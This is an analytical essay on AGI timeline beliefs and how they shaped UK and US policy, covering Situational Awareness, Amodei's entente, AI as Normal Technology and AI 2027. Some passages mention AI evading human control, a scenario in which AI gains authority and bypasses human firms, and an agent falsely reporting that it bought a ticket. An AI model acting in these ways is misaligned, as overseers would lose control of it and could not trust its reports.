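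In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak openly relied on other people's warnings. He quoted the extinction statement and argued that leaders had a duty to act when so many of the companies building AI were warning about it. But he called loss of control an unlikely and extreme case, noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He could therefore announce an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test new models, without holding the San Francisco view. He also promised not to rush into regulation and described almost £1 billion of spending on a supercomputer.

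A week later he hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Every country represented, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks. Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the declaration covers risks from bias and misinformation to misuse and loss of control. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm, but did not forecast when. Some of the governments also agreed with companies to test models before release. Bengio, who had changed his mind months earlier, agreed to chair an international scientific report on AI, which gave him a formal role in informing governments.

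### Washington: one order and nine forums

President Biden also began to talk about machines that might surpass people. He recounted an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning" (O'Shaughnessy, 2023, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*). The safety commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies that summer applied only to models more powerful than the best then available.

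On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that covered both future and existing AI systems. Developers had to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, and share the results of its safety tests. That threshold was about five times outside researchers' estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. The dangers that justified this reporting included help with biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and workers' rights. Biden was preparing for more dangerous models within a few years, but people could support the order without believing that those models would transform the economy.

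Organised advocacy, as well as ChatGPT, contributed to this. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an account of the AI debate based on interviews by POLITICO, reports that the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank, played a crucial role in drafting the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Ajeya Cotra had written her forecasts. The foundation also funded staff in the three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to investigate AI. One defender of these groups pointed out that they had begun building their network almost a decade earlier. The money helps explain why people with detailed proposals were already in place when politicians became interested, though it doesn't show whether the proposals were good.

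Schumer convened nine closed forums on AI between September and December. They had no common text that set out a view on timelines, and their subjects ranged from elections and copyright to "doomsday scenarios". After one in October, he said participants had disagreed about catastrophic risk, but "when it's that severe, we can't take the risk". Senator Cory Booker was more concerned about AI that employers already used to sort job applications. Lieu wondered why the groups warning of catastrophe rarely asked him to regulate facial recognition.

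### The objection from Carnegie, and the reply

Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the most thorough objection of the period in September. He argued that the sense of urgency came from assuming that more data and computing power would keep producing better AI, as they had recently. He warned that good training text might run out, that investors might stop funding the rising costs, and that the models still invented basic facts. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, made a similar point about Sunak's October speech, calling extrapolation "a very inexact process" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023).

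O'Shaughnessy also worried about what politicians would do with the belief. Their attention is limited, and he thought the White House commitments had let companies avoid responsibility for products already on sale. He thought licences for training advanced models would burden small firms and open-source developers, and that treating AI as a security emergency would move decisions into forums that exclude civil rights groups. He also warned that expecting superintelligence soon could push Washington towards chip restrictions whose benefits did not justify the risk of conflict with China.

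Sunak and Bengio both answered this kind of objection by pointing to the stakes. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio accepted that superhuman AI might take decades, but argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention when the harm could be so large. This is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show which preparations are worth their cost. Testing models for help with cyberattacks is fairly cheap and useful on almost any timeline. A licensing system or a much harsher chip embargo costs a great deal even if AGI is forty years away, so an official needs more confidence that AGI is near before choosing either.

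The technical part of O'Shaughnessy's case has held up less well than the rest, because investors kept paying for larger training runs and the models kept improving. His warning about chip restrictions doesn't depend on whether he was right about the trend, since officials can overreact to a predicted date even if it turns out to be correct.

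## How the near-term view reached the White House, 2024 to January 2025

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. By his account, he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI regarded this as a leak (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). In June he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays on the decade ahead, and he also founded an investment fund for AGI. The essays predicted AGI by about 2027, superintelligence by the end of the decade and, between the two, an American government project to build superintelligence before China.

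Little in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was new to people in the field. Axios (2024) described the 165-page document as a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, with a lot of speculation. But it connected claims about training budgets to claims about war in one document, so an official could follow the whole argument in a weekend. In September 2024, Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media.

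### From GPT-4 to AGI

Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Algorithms had been getting more efficient at about the same rate. He multiplies the two to get "effective compute", which therefore grew about tenfold a year:

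10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10

He estimated that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected a further rise of three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five. If the next 100,000-fold increase improved the models as much as the last one had, they would outperform people with doctorates.

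The trend rates give only four orders of magnitude in four years. The fifth requires either a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he called plausible, or algorithmic progress faster than the trend.

He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. A chatbot in mid-2024 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. In his view, a model that stayed coherent over millions of tokens could do the equivalent of several months' work. If it could also use a computer and had the background that a new employee picks up in the first weeks, it would resemble a remote colleague.

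The growth rates are fairly well supported, but they don't establish the comparison with schoolchildren. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that models and teenagers have strengths too different to measure on one scale. A typical teenager can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Developers were also running out of good text to train on. Aschenbrenner admitted that this created a "very real chance" of a stall, but answered that the laboratories had overcome every earlier obstacle and were investing heavily in solving this one, a response Kannegieter called faith.

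New models settled part of this dispute within months. Kannegieter had argued that language models could not reason, and pointed to a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, on which the best system scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In December its successor, o3, scored 76% on ARC, and 88% with far more computing power. Aschenbrenner had correctly predicted gains from longer thinking. But the models still made things up, and an automated researcher would be of little use if it built on its own false claims.

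### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's argument requires AI to automate only one job, that of the AI researcher, which people do entirely on computers. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory. He thinks they could make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress, an improvement of five orders of magnitude, in a year or less.

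This is a claim that about a million times more effort would make research ten times faster. If speed rose as a power of effort, the power would be one sixth:

(10^6)^(1/6) = 10

Ten times as many researchers would then speed up the work by only 47%. Aschenbrenner calls the estimate conservative, and by this measure it is. But a power law may be the wrong model. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and the number of chips wouldn't grow with the number of researchers. If a laboratory can learn certain things only by training large models, then beyond some point adding researchers won't make it any faster.

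He considers this the most important bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. Colleagues at the laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and pointless runs could save a factor of three to ten. A good part of his predicted tenfold acceleration thus rests on informal guesses by a few insiders. He also passes on an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. One possible answer is that talented researchers can't do much without large computers, which would also limit the 100 million automated researchers.

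Incomplete automation would also slow progress. If machines did 70% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go a little over three times as fast. Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years for automating the last difficult parts of research, which is why he puts superintelligence at the end of the decade rather than in 2028.

### From superintelligence to a government project

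In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could produce a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology in one to three years, or possibly in a few months if the takeoff were fast enough. He attributes the American-led coalition's defeat of Iraq in 1991 to a lead of that size. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands.

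Aschenbrenner's argument depends on faster research soon producing better weapons, although someone still has to test them and build them in large numbers. He expects robots to take over the factories. His argument also depends on the leading country being able to disarm a nuclear power. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines while swarms of tiny drones sabotaged missiles on land. If disarming a nuclear power proved impossible, a nuclear-armed country could fall decades behind and still deter an invasion, as North Korea does now.

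He thought China could compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity generating capacity as the United States had in total. He considered security at American laboratories so poor that theft was almost trivial, so he thought chip controls weren't enough and also wanted the laboratories guarded like weapons sites. He dismissed arms control treaties because either side could gain so much by breaking out of one.

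In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 officials will be frightened enough to merge the leading laboratories into some kind of national effort. He compares Washington's complacency about AI with February 2020, when few American officials took Covid seriously. Within weeks, Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP in response. He presents the merger mainly as a forecast. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that computing will grow, that AGI will arrive and that it will matter militarily, but disputes that a state takeover follows. The forecast is also rather loose, since Aschenbrenner would count an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing as fulfilling it, and governments sign such contracts for technologies far less important than superintelligence.

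### Amodei's "entente"

Dario Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about using AI to cure diseases and end poverty, in October 2024. He avoided the term AGI and wrote instead of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He rejected the idea that it would transform the world almost at once, because experiments on living things take time and human institutions move slowly.

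In the part on geopolitics, Amodei adopted an idea that he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, as Transformer notes. A coalition of democracies, the "entente", would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and deny or delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his description of the next step. The coalition would use AI for military superiority ("the stick") and offer its benefits ("the carrot") to countries that supported a strategy of promoting democracy. The remaining autocracies would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain.

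Amodei's plan requires less than Aschenbrenner's, because a temporary advantage would be enough if the coalition used it to strike a lasting bargain. But it also assumes that the democracies would stay together and share what they promised, and that Chinese leaders would rather risk losing power under a deal than fight or start a crash programme. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, called the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His objection, which also applies to Aschenbrenner's plan, was that nobody knew how to control AGI, so the winner of the race would lose control like everyone else.

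### The race argument

With the details removed, both essays support an argument that became common in Washington:

1. AGI will probably exist within a few years.
2. AI will then improve very fast, because it will do the research.
3. Whoever is ahead at that point will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. So the United States should deny China advanced chips and build its own AI as fast as possible.

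Transformer reports that the three premises spread through American policy circles after ChatGPT. In January 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, who writes Programmable Mutter, described a very similar set of beliefs and called it the "New Washington Consensus". His version includes the premise that America's great advantage is its control over the chips needed to train powerful AI.

The case for chip controls depends heavily on short timelines. The controls slow China down, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. If they delay China by five years, they are very valuable if AGI arrives within that time, but may do more harm than good if it arrives in thirty years. The case also depends on the assumptions that China is racing towards AGI, or would be if it had the chips, and that the American winner could control what it had built.

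The conclusion requires all three premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. An official who gave each premise even odds, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three being true at one in eight. That may still be enough to justify chip controls, which have other uses, but it is weak support for a wartime economy.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose capability means the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI can complete. If it doubles every four months, a six-month lead is worth a factor of

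2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

and if it doubles every twelve months, the same lead is worth

2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4

When the follower's AI can manage ten-hour tasks, the leader's can manage 28-hour tasks at the fast rate and 14-hour tasks at the slow one. That difference would be valuable in business and espionage. But the ratio doesn't grow while both sides improve at the same pace, and at either rate the follower matches the leader's current AI in six months. The leader gains lasting dominance only if it uses those six months to do something the follower can't undo.

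The calculation changes if progress speeds up at some threshold, for example if capability doubles every month instead of every year once AI starts to do its own research. The leader crosses the threshold 1.4 times as capable as the follower. When the follower crosses it six months later, the leader has doubled six times and is 64 times as capable. Aschenbrenner's whole case for the importance of months depends on a jump like this. Even then, the follower also speeds up, and the gap closes if the leader has reached a physical limit by that time. The follower may also avoid the six-month wait by stealing the leader's model.

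A factor of 64 in task length is hard to picture as a difference in ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough estimate, based partly on exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that ten times more effective compute corresponds to about one standard deviation of human performance. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month lead is half a standard deviation, the difference between an average candidate and one who outscores 69% of candidates. If it grew by five orders of magnitude in a year, a six-month lead would be 2.5 standard deviations, the difference between an average candidate and roughly the best in 160. This second figure extrapolates well beyond the models the estimate came from.

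Returns to compute diminish steeply, so halving China's supply of chips wouldn't halve what its models can do, though it might halve how many copies of them China can run.

### The last three months of the Biden administration

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. In it he ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster, and made foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for intelligence collection. The AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up a year earlier, became the companies' main point of contact in government and was to test new models before release. The administration wrote that the causes of recent progress, including better algorithms, more efficient chips and heavy investment, showed little sign of letting up.

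The memorandum did not give a date for AGI. When Jake Sullivan presented it, he said the government had to be ready for a whole spectrum of outcomes in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. A sensible official who was very uncertain about timelines would say the same. This was a large change from 2016, when a White House committee thought that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

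The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, went much further in November. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a priority rating that would give them first access to materials. It defined AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. The commission had no power to make policy, and Congress did not set up the programme before Biden left office.

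Supporters of an American lead disagreed about a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), whose footnotes cite the commission's report, Aschenbrenner's essays and Ivanka Trump's post, warned that a project built from existing parts could have Chinese sabotage hidden in its data centres. Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, had both warned about China for years, but in March 2025 they came out against the idea (Nusca, *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, 2025).

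On 13 January 2025, a week before the end of Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export controls from China and a few dozen other countries to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could still buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The rest, including India, Poland and Switzerland, were limited to about 50,000 advanced chips per country up to 2027, with more for buyers who met security conditions. The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, covering unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The next day Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to offer federal land for giant AI data centres, aiming to have them running by the end of 2027.

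The Diffusion Rule is better evidence of a near-term outlook than the chip controls of 2022. It offended friendly governments and American chip companies, and a government doesn't usually risk that over a technology it doesn't expect to matter until the 2040s. The dates in the two January measures cluster around 2027. Smuggling may explain part of the rule, because chips were reaching China through third countries and the Commerce Department gave that as a reason. But the department could have inspected buyers to stop smuggling without also capping exports to whole countries.

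### What officials said they believed

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, explained the thinking to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025, about six weeks after leaving office. The interview was headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan didn't like the term AGI, but he expected systems that fitted it within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He thought they would bring profound economic, military and intelligence advantages, and that American security depended on staying ahead.

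Other officials remembered a range of beliefs. Graham Webster interviewed several of them for WIRED. In his account, which Programmable Mutter quotes, key officials thought AI was approaching one or more inflection points that could give a country major advantages, and some thought that AGI or a self-improving system might arrive soon. Farrell suspects that self-improvement was the crucial idea, because if the first AGI could improve itself and then speed up every other science, lost chip sales and bad relations with Beijing would matter little by comparison. Webster's interviews don't establish this inference.

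These are recollections, and people who made a big bet have reason to describe it as far-sighted. Farrell's description is stronger evidence on this point because he published it in January 2025, while Biden was still in office, based it on informal conversations with people in foreign and technology policy, and did not share the belief himself. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote that same month that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China.

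The belief doesn't seem to have governed the administration as a whole. When Klein pressed Buchanan on what the government had planned for people's jobs, Buchanan had little to describe in the way of a finished policy. An administration convinced that machines would soon match people at most cognitive work would surely have had one. The belief was apparently strongest among staff who worked on China and chips.

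### Why the belief is concentrated in San Francisco

Buchanan also observed that AI was the first revolutionary technology in modern times that the Pentagon had not funded. The government had known more than anyone outside it during the nuclear and space programmes, but it learned what was coming in AI largely from the companies and people close to them.

The companies did have some real information that outsiders lacked. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so its staff had seven months to get used to a model that surprised people outside the company. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show new models to the AI Safety Institute before release, which let a few officials see them early too. But insiders were only months ahead. Kannegieter pointed out that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in mid-2024 that the models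 in its laboratories were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. OpenAI released o1 about three months later.

The heads of the companies grew more confident around the time of o1 and o3, when they had seen new results and had also just become able to sell them. Hassabis's estimate of three to five years was shorter than his earlier one. In the autumn of 2024 he had said "as soon as 10 years", according to *The case for AGI by 2030*, which also describes growing confidence from Altman and Amodei. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim for superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*.

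Recruitment would produce agreement within AI laboratories even if their staff had no inside information. If a tenth of qualified engineers expect AGI soon, and they are nine times as likely as the rest to take a job at a laboratory, half of its recruits will hold that view. An official who visits and finds half the staff convinced has learned much less than she might think, because many of them were convinced before they arrived.

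The people involved also know each other. Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was happening, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories. He listed "SF-gossip" among his sources and thanked people including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led his old team at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy. In *IV. The Project* he described a "weirdly-small circle" whose members work on scaling during the day and spend weekends together. If ten members of such a circle all give 2027 as their date, they may be repeating one or two original judgements.

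Philanthropic funding helped bring those judgements to Washington. Open Philanthropy, financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded RAND, the Georgetown centre and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer's article on this network reports that the foundation also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, which also supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. That funding might be expected to soften the article's criticism of the foundation's network, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

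Companies had simpler, commercial motives. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War". His company, Scale AI, had already received a Pentagon deal worth $249 million. Aschenbrenner's fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all gain from the build-out he called for. Transformer reports that the fund has grown to more than $1.5 billion.

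### Does the origin of a belief count against it?

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, argues that AGI is useful to the companies because it is always about to arrive. In the institute's view, the prospect keeps investors paying for larger data centres and lets governments put off dealing with the systems people already use. The institute repeats a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI financially, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. It also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed to meet its own goals after the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI.

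Transformer focuses on the rivalry with China, which it thinks the industry has overstated. It notes that companies have cited the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said America wins by sharing its technology. In 2024, opponents of a Californian safety bill, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

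None of this shows that AGI is far away. Nvidia and Anthropic both stood to gain from their own positions on China, so an official can't tell which to believe from their interests alone. A chief executive's confidence is weak evidence, since he would probably express it whether or not AGI was near. The growth in compute and the results of o3 are better evidence because they don't depend on anybody's motives, and outsiders could check them.

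Farrell's objections in Programmable Mutter can be checked. He doubted that AGI was close, and he thought that national security officials greatly overrated their ability to control where a technology goes. He also passed on the writer Dan Wang's worry that China was building physical industries such as renewable energy while America thought about virtual ones. If AGI came late or not at all, Washington would have used its leverage over chips in the wrong contest. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule's terms, almost four months after the officials who wrote it left office.

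## The case for gradual change, and the replies to it

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Less than two weeks later, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expected AI to transform the world about as much, and about as slowly, as electricity did.

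The word "normal" misled some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they meant governments should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and stop picturing it as something like a separate species. They didn't mean that AI was unimportant or its effects predictable. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

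### The stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to a change in society into four stages. The examples and measures below come from slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | New methods need new ideas and fresh data |
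| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Developers have to make products reliable, partly by learning from their use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People learn and change habits at human speed |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, business models and laws have to change |

Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, and a research tool built on it is an innovation. Diffusion, which covers the last two stages, begins when law firms take up the tool. Jotwell reports that Narayanan and Kapoor place most of the recent advances in generative AI in the first stage, invention.

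Later stages can also hold back earlier ones. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to find rare and dangerous situations on real roads, but couldn't put many cars there until the cars were fairly safe. Each round of learning had to wait for the previous one. Narayanan thinks language models now face the same limit, because they have already learned most of what they can from the internet.

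He and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but the capability changes little until they use it for something important. An early survey found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan's slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers were about 25% more productive while using generative AI. Almost a year after OpenAI added its first "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

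Benchmarks measure only the first stage. GPT-4's bar exam score was impressive, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. A test has "construct validity" if it measures what people use it to measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor think most AI benchmarks have little of it when people use them to predict effects on employment.

### What happened when factories electrified

Their main historical evidence is the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with a big motor kept the old layout. As Roots of Progress explains in *big tech transitions are slow*, the large gains came only after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work, about fifty years after the motor's invention.

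Beger's *The Installation Trap* reports that electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Productivity, measured as output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew hardly any faster until 1919, then grew by 5.3% a year over the next decade.

This is evidence of a long delay between installing a technology and benefiting from it, but it is a single case. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison, and gives equal weight to the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't come from radical new technologies, and to the information technology boom, which ended disappointingly early. A delay therefore doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far harder to understand than electricity. Engineers could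 predict what a motor would do, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens largely accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly at first but denies that this makes it a normal technology. A gradual process and an accelerating one can look the same in their early years, so a slow start is weak evidence about which is under way.

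### How one slow step holds back the rest

Suppose a planning office takes 100 days to decide on an application. Staff spend 80 days reading, checking and drafting, and the law requires a further 20 days for public consultation. If AI makes the staff's work ten times faster, they finish in 8 days, but the consultation still takes 20:

100 / (80/10 + 20) = 100 / 28 ≈ 3.6

AI sped up the staff's work, which is four-fifths of the process, tenfold, but the office as a whole is only 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the staff's work instantly, the office would be only five times as fast.

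Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of a process s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing the delay. Earlier technologies have already made many office tasks quick, and the remaining slow steps tend to depend on regulation or other people. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write ten times as many documents, the court won't reach a judgment any sooner.

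The same formula also allows for a sudden change. Suppose AI can do tasks a thousand times faster than people. Automating 80% of a process makes it five times faster, automating 99% makes it about 91 times faster, and automating all of it makes it a thousand times faster. Most of the gain comes from automating the last 1%. Someone who expects AI to take over every step can therefore accept that its effects are modest today and still expect an upheaval later.

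### Why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Human brains have changed little since the Stone Age, but people have become vastly more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people using AI, and doubt that AI alone would have much advantage.

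Chess is an exception because enormous amounts of calculation help a player win. They think few important tasks are like that, and they made two testable predictions. AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An election depends partly on chance and on facts that nobody has, so they think skilled forecasters with simple software are already nearly as accurate as possible.

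Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor said he had missed the point, because they were comparing AI with modern teams and their tools, which perform better as the tools improve. Their answer holds only while people improve on what the AI would do alone. In chess, a person who overrules a modern program usually makes the move worse, so a person using AI plays no better than the AI alone. If that happened in military planning or scientific research, their comparison would no longer be reassuring.

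They also think people can control AI by limiting what it may do and checking its work, without first ensuring that it shares human values. Companies already use such methods for software and employees they don't fully trust. Checking is the weak point, because it gets harder as the work gets harder for people to understand.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor base their advice on the idea that AI does good or harm when people deploy it. Governments that believe superintelligence is near tend to favour non-proliferation, which limits how many people and states can obtain powerful AI. Chip export controls do this, as would licences for training large models or a ban on publishing their weights.

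The two authors object that such limits are hard to enforce because the methods are widely known and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They also worry that non-proliferation would make society more fragile. If a few companies hold all the powerful models, one theft or mistake can do enormous damage, and the people who defend hospitals and banks may lack the tools that attackers have.

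They prefer resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source. A government worried about AI-written fraud could improve email filters and bank checks, which work no matter which AI model criminals use. One worried about AI-assisted biological attacks could require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA. Governments would have reason to take these steps even if AI progress stopped.

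Resilience is a good policy for harms that recur and are survivable, because defenders learn from each one. It helps much less against a one-time catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that spreads before anyone can make a vaccine. In that case, non-proliferation could be justified even if it delayed the danger by only two years, provided governments used those years to prepare. The value of the delay depends heavily on how dangerous one expects AI to become, so a government can't choose between the two policies without a view on how capable AI will be.

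### AI 2027 and the limits of slow adoption

Kokotajlo's group set their scenario at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can help with AI research. In early 2026 its AI assistants make algorithmic progress 50% faster. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of an AI that is better at coding than any person. The copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only about four times as fast, because the company still needs computing power for experiments and good judgement about which to run. A later AI that also has better research judgement than any person raises the speedup to about 50 times, and superintelligence follows within months.

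The authors therefore included bottlenecks in their numbers, despite their dramatic conclusion. *State of play of AI progress*, a more sceptical analysis on Interconnects, identifies the central assumption as the step from coding agents to research agents that understand experiments better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a similar threshold, a system that can handle the whole cycle from choosing research questions to testing new models.

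In *AI 2027*, slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone. OpenBrain's best system is doing research in its data centre while most firms are still adjusting to older models. Hospitals' outdated records software doesn't slow that research, and a country that has barely adopted AI can still face a rival's superhuman cyberweapons. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, both governments have strong reasons to give AI more authority before they know whether it is safe. Later the AI directs the building of robot factories and increasingly bypasses the firms whose caution was expected to slow change.

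Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the outside world also limits the research. They think a company can't develop an AI with broad practical competence by improving code in a data centre, because competence comes from working on real problems and seeing what happens. Reed (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He accepts that companies may automate AI research, but expects the resulting AI to be very good at AI research and much less good at everything else. If he is right, companies would have to put their systems to work in the outside world, where change is slow, to make them generally capable, so adoption would matter again.

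Both replies are plausible for surgery, diplomacy or running a factory. They are weaker for computer hacking, because an AI can practise it inside a data centre at machine speed and could do serious harm with it even without any general competence.

### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025 members of both groups attended a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Late that year Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, wrote the first draft.

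They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology, with gradual adoption and modest effects on the pace of research, until "strong AGI" exists. They used that term for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that things won't be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed in that case.

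The groups also expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, possibly by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would have been very surprised if AI in 2029 still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris. A system can succeed at a task on average and still occasionally fail in ways no travel agent would, such as getting lost on a website and then falsely reporting that it bought the ticket. The groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo's side agreed "only barely". His median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. When they published *AI 2027*, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, all later than the title year.

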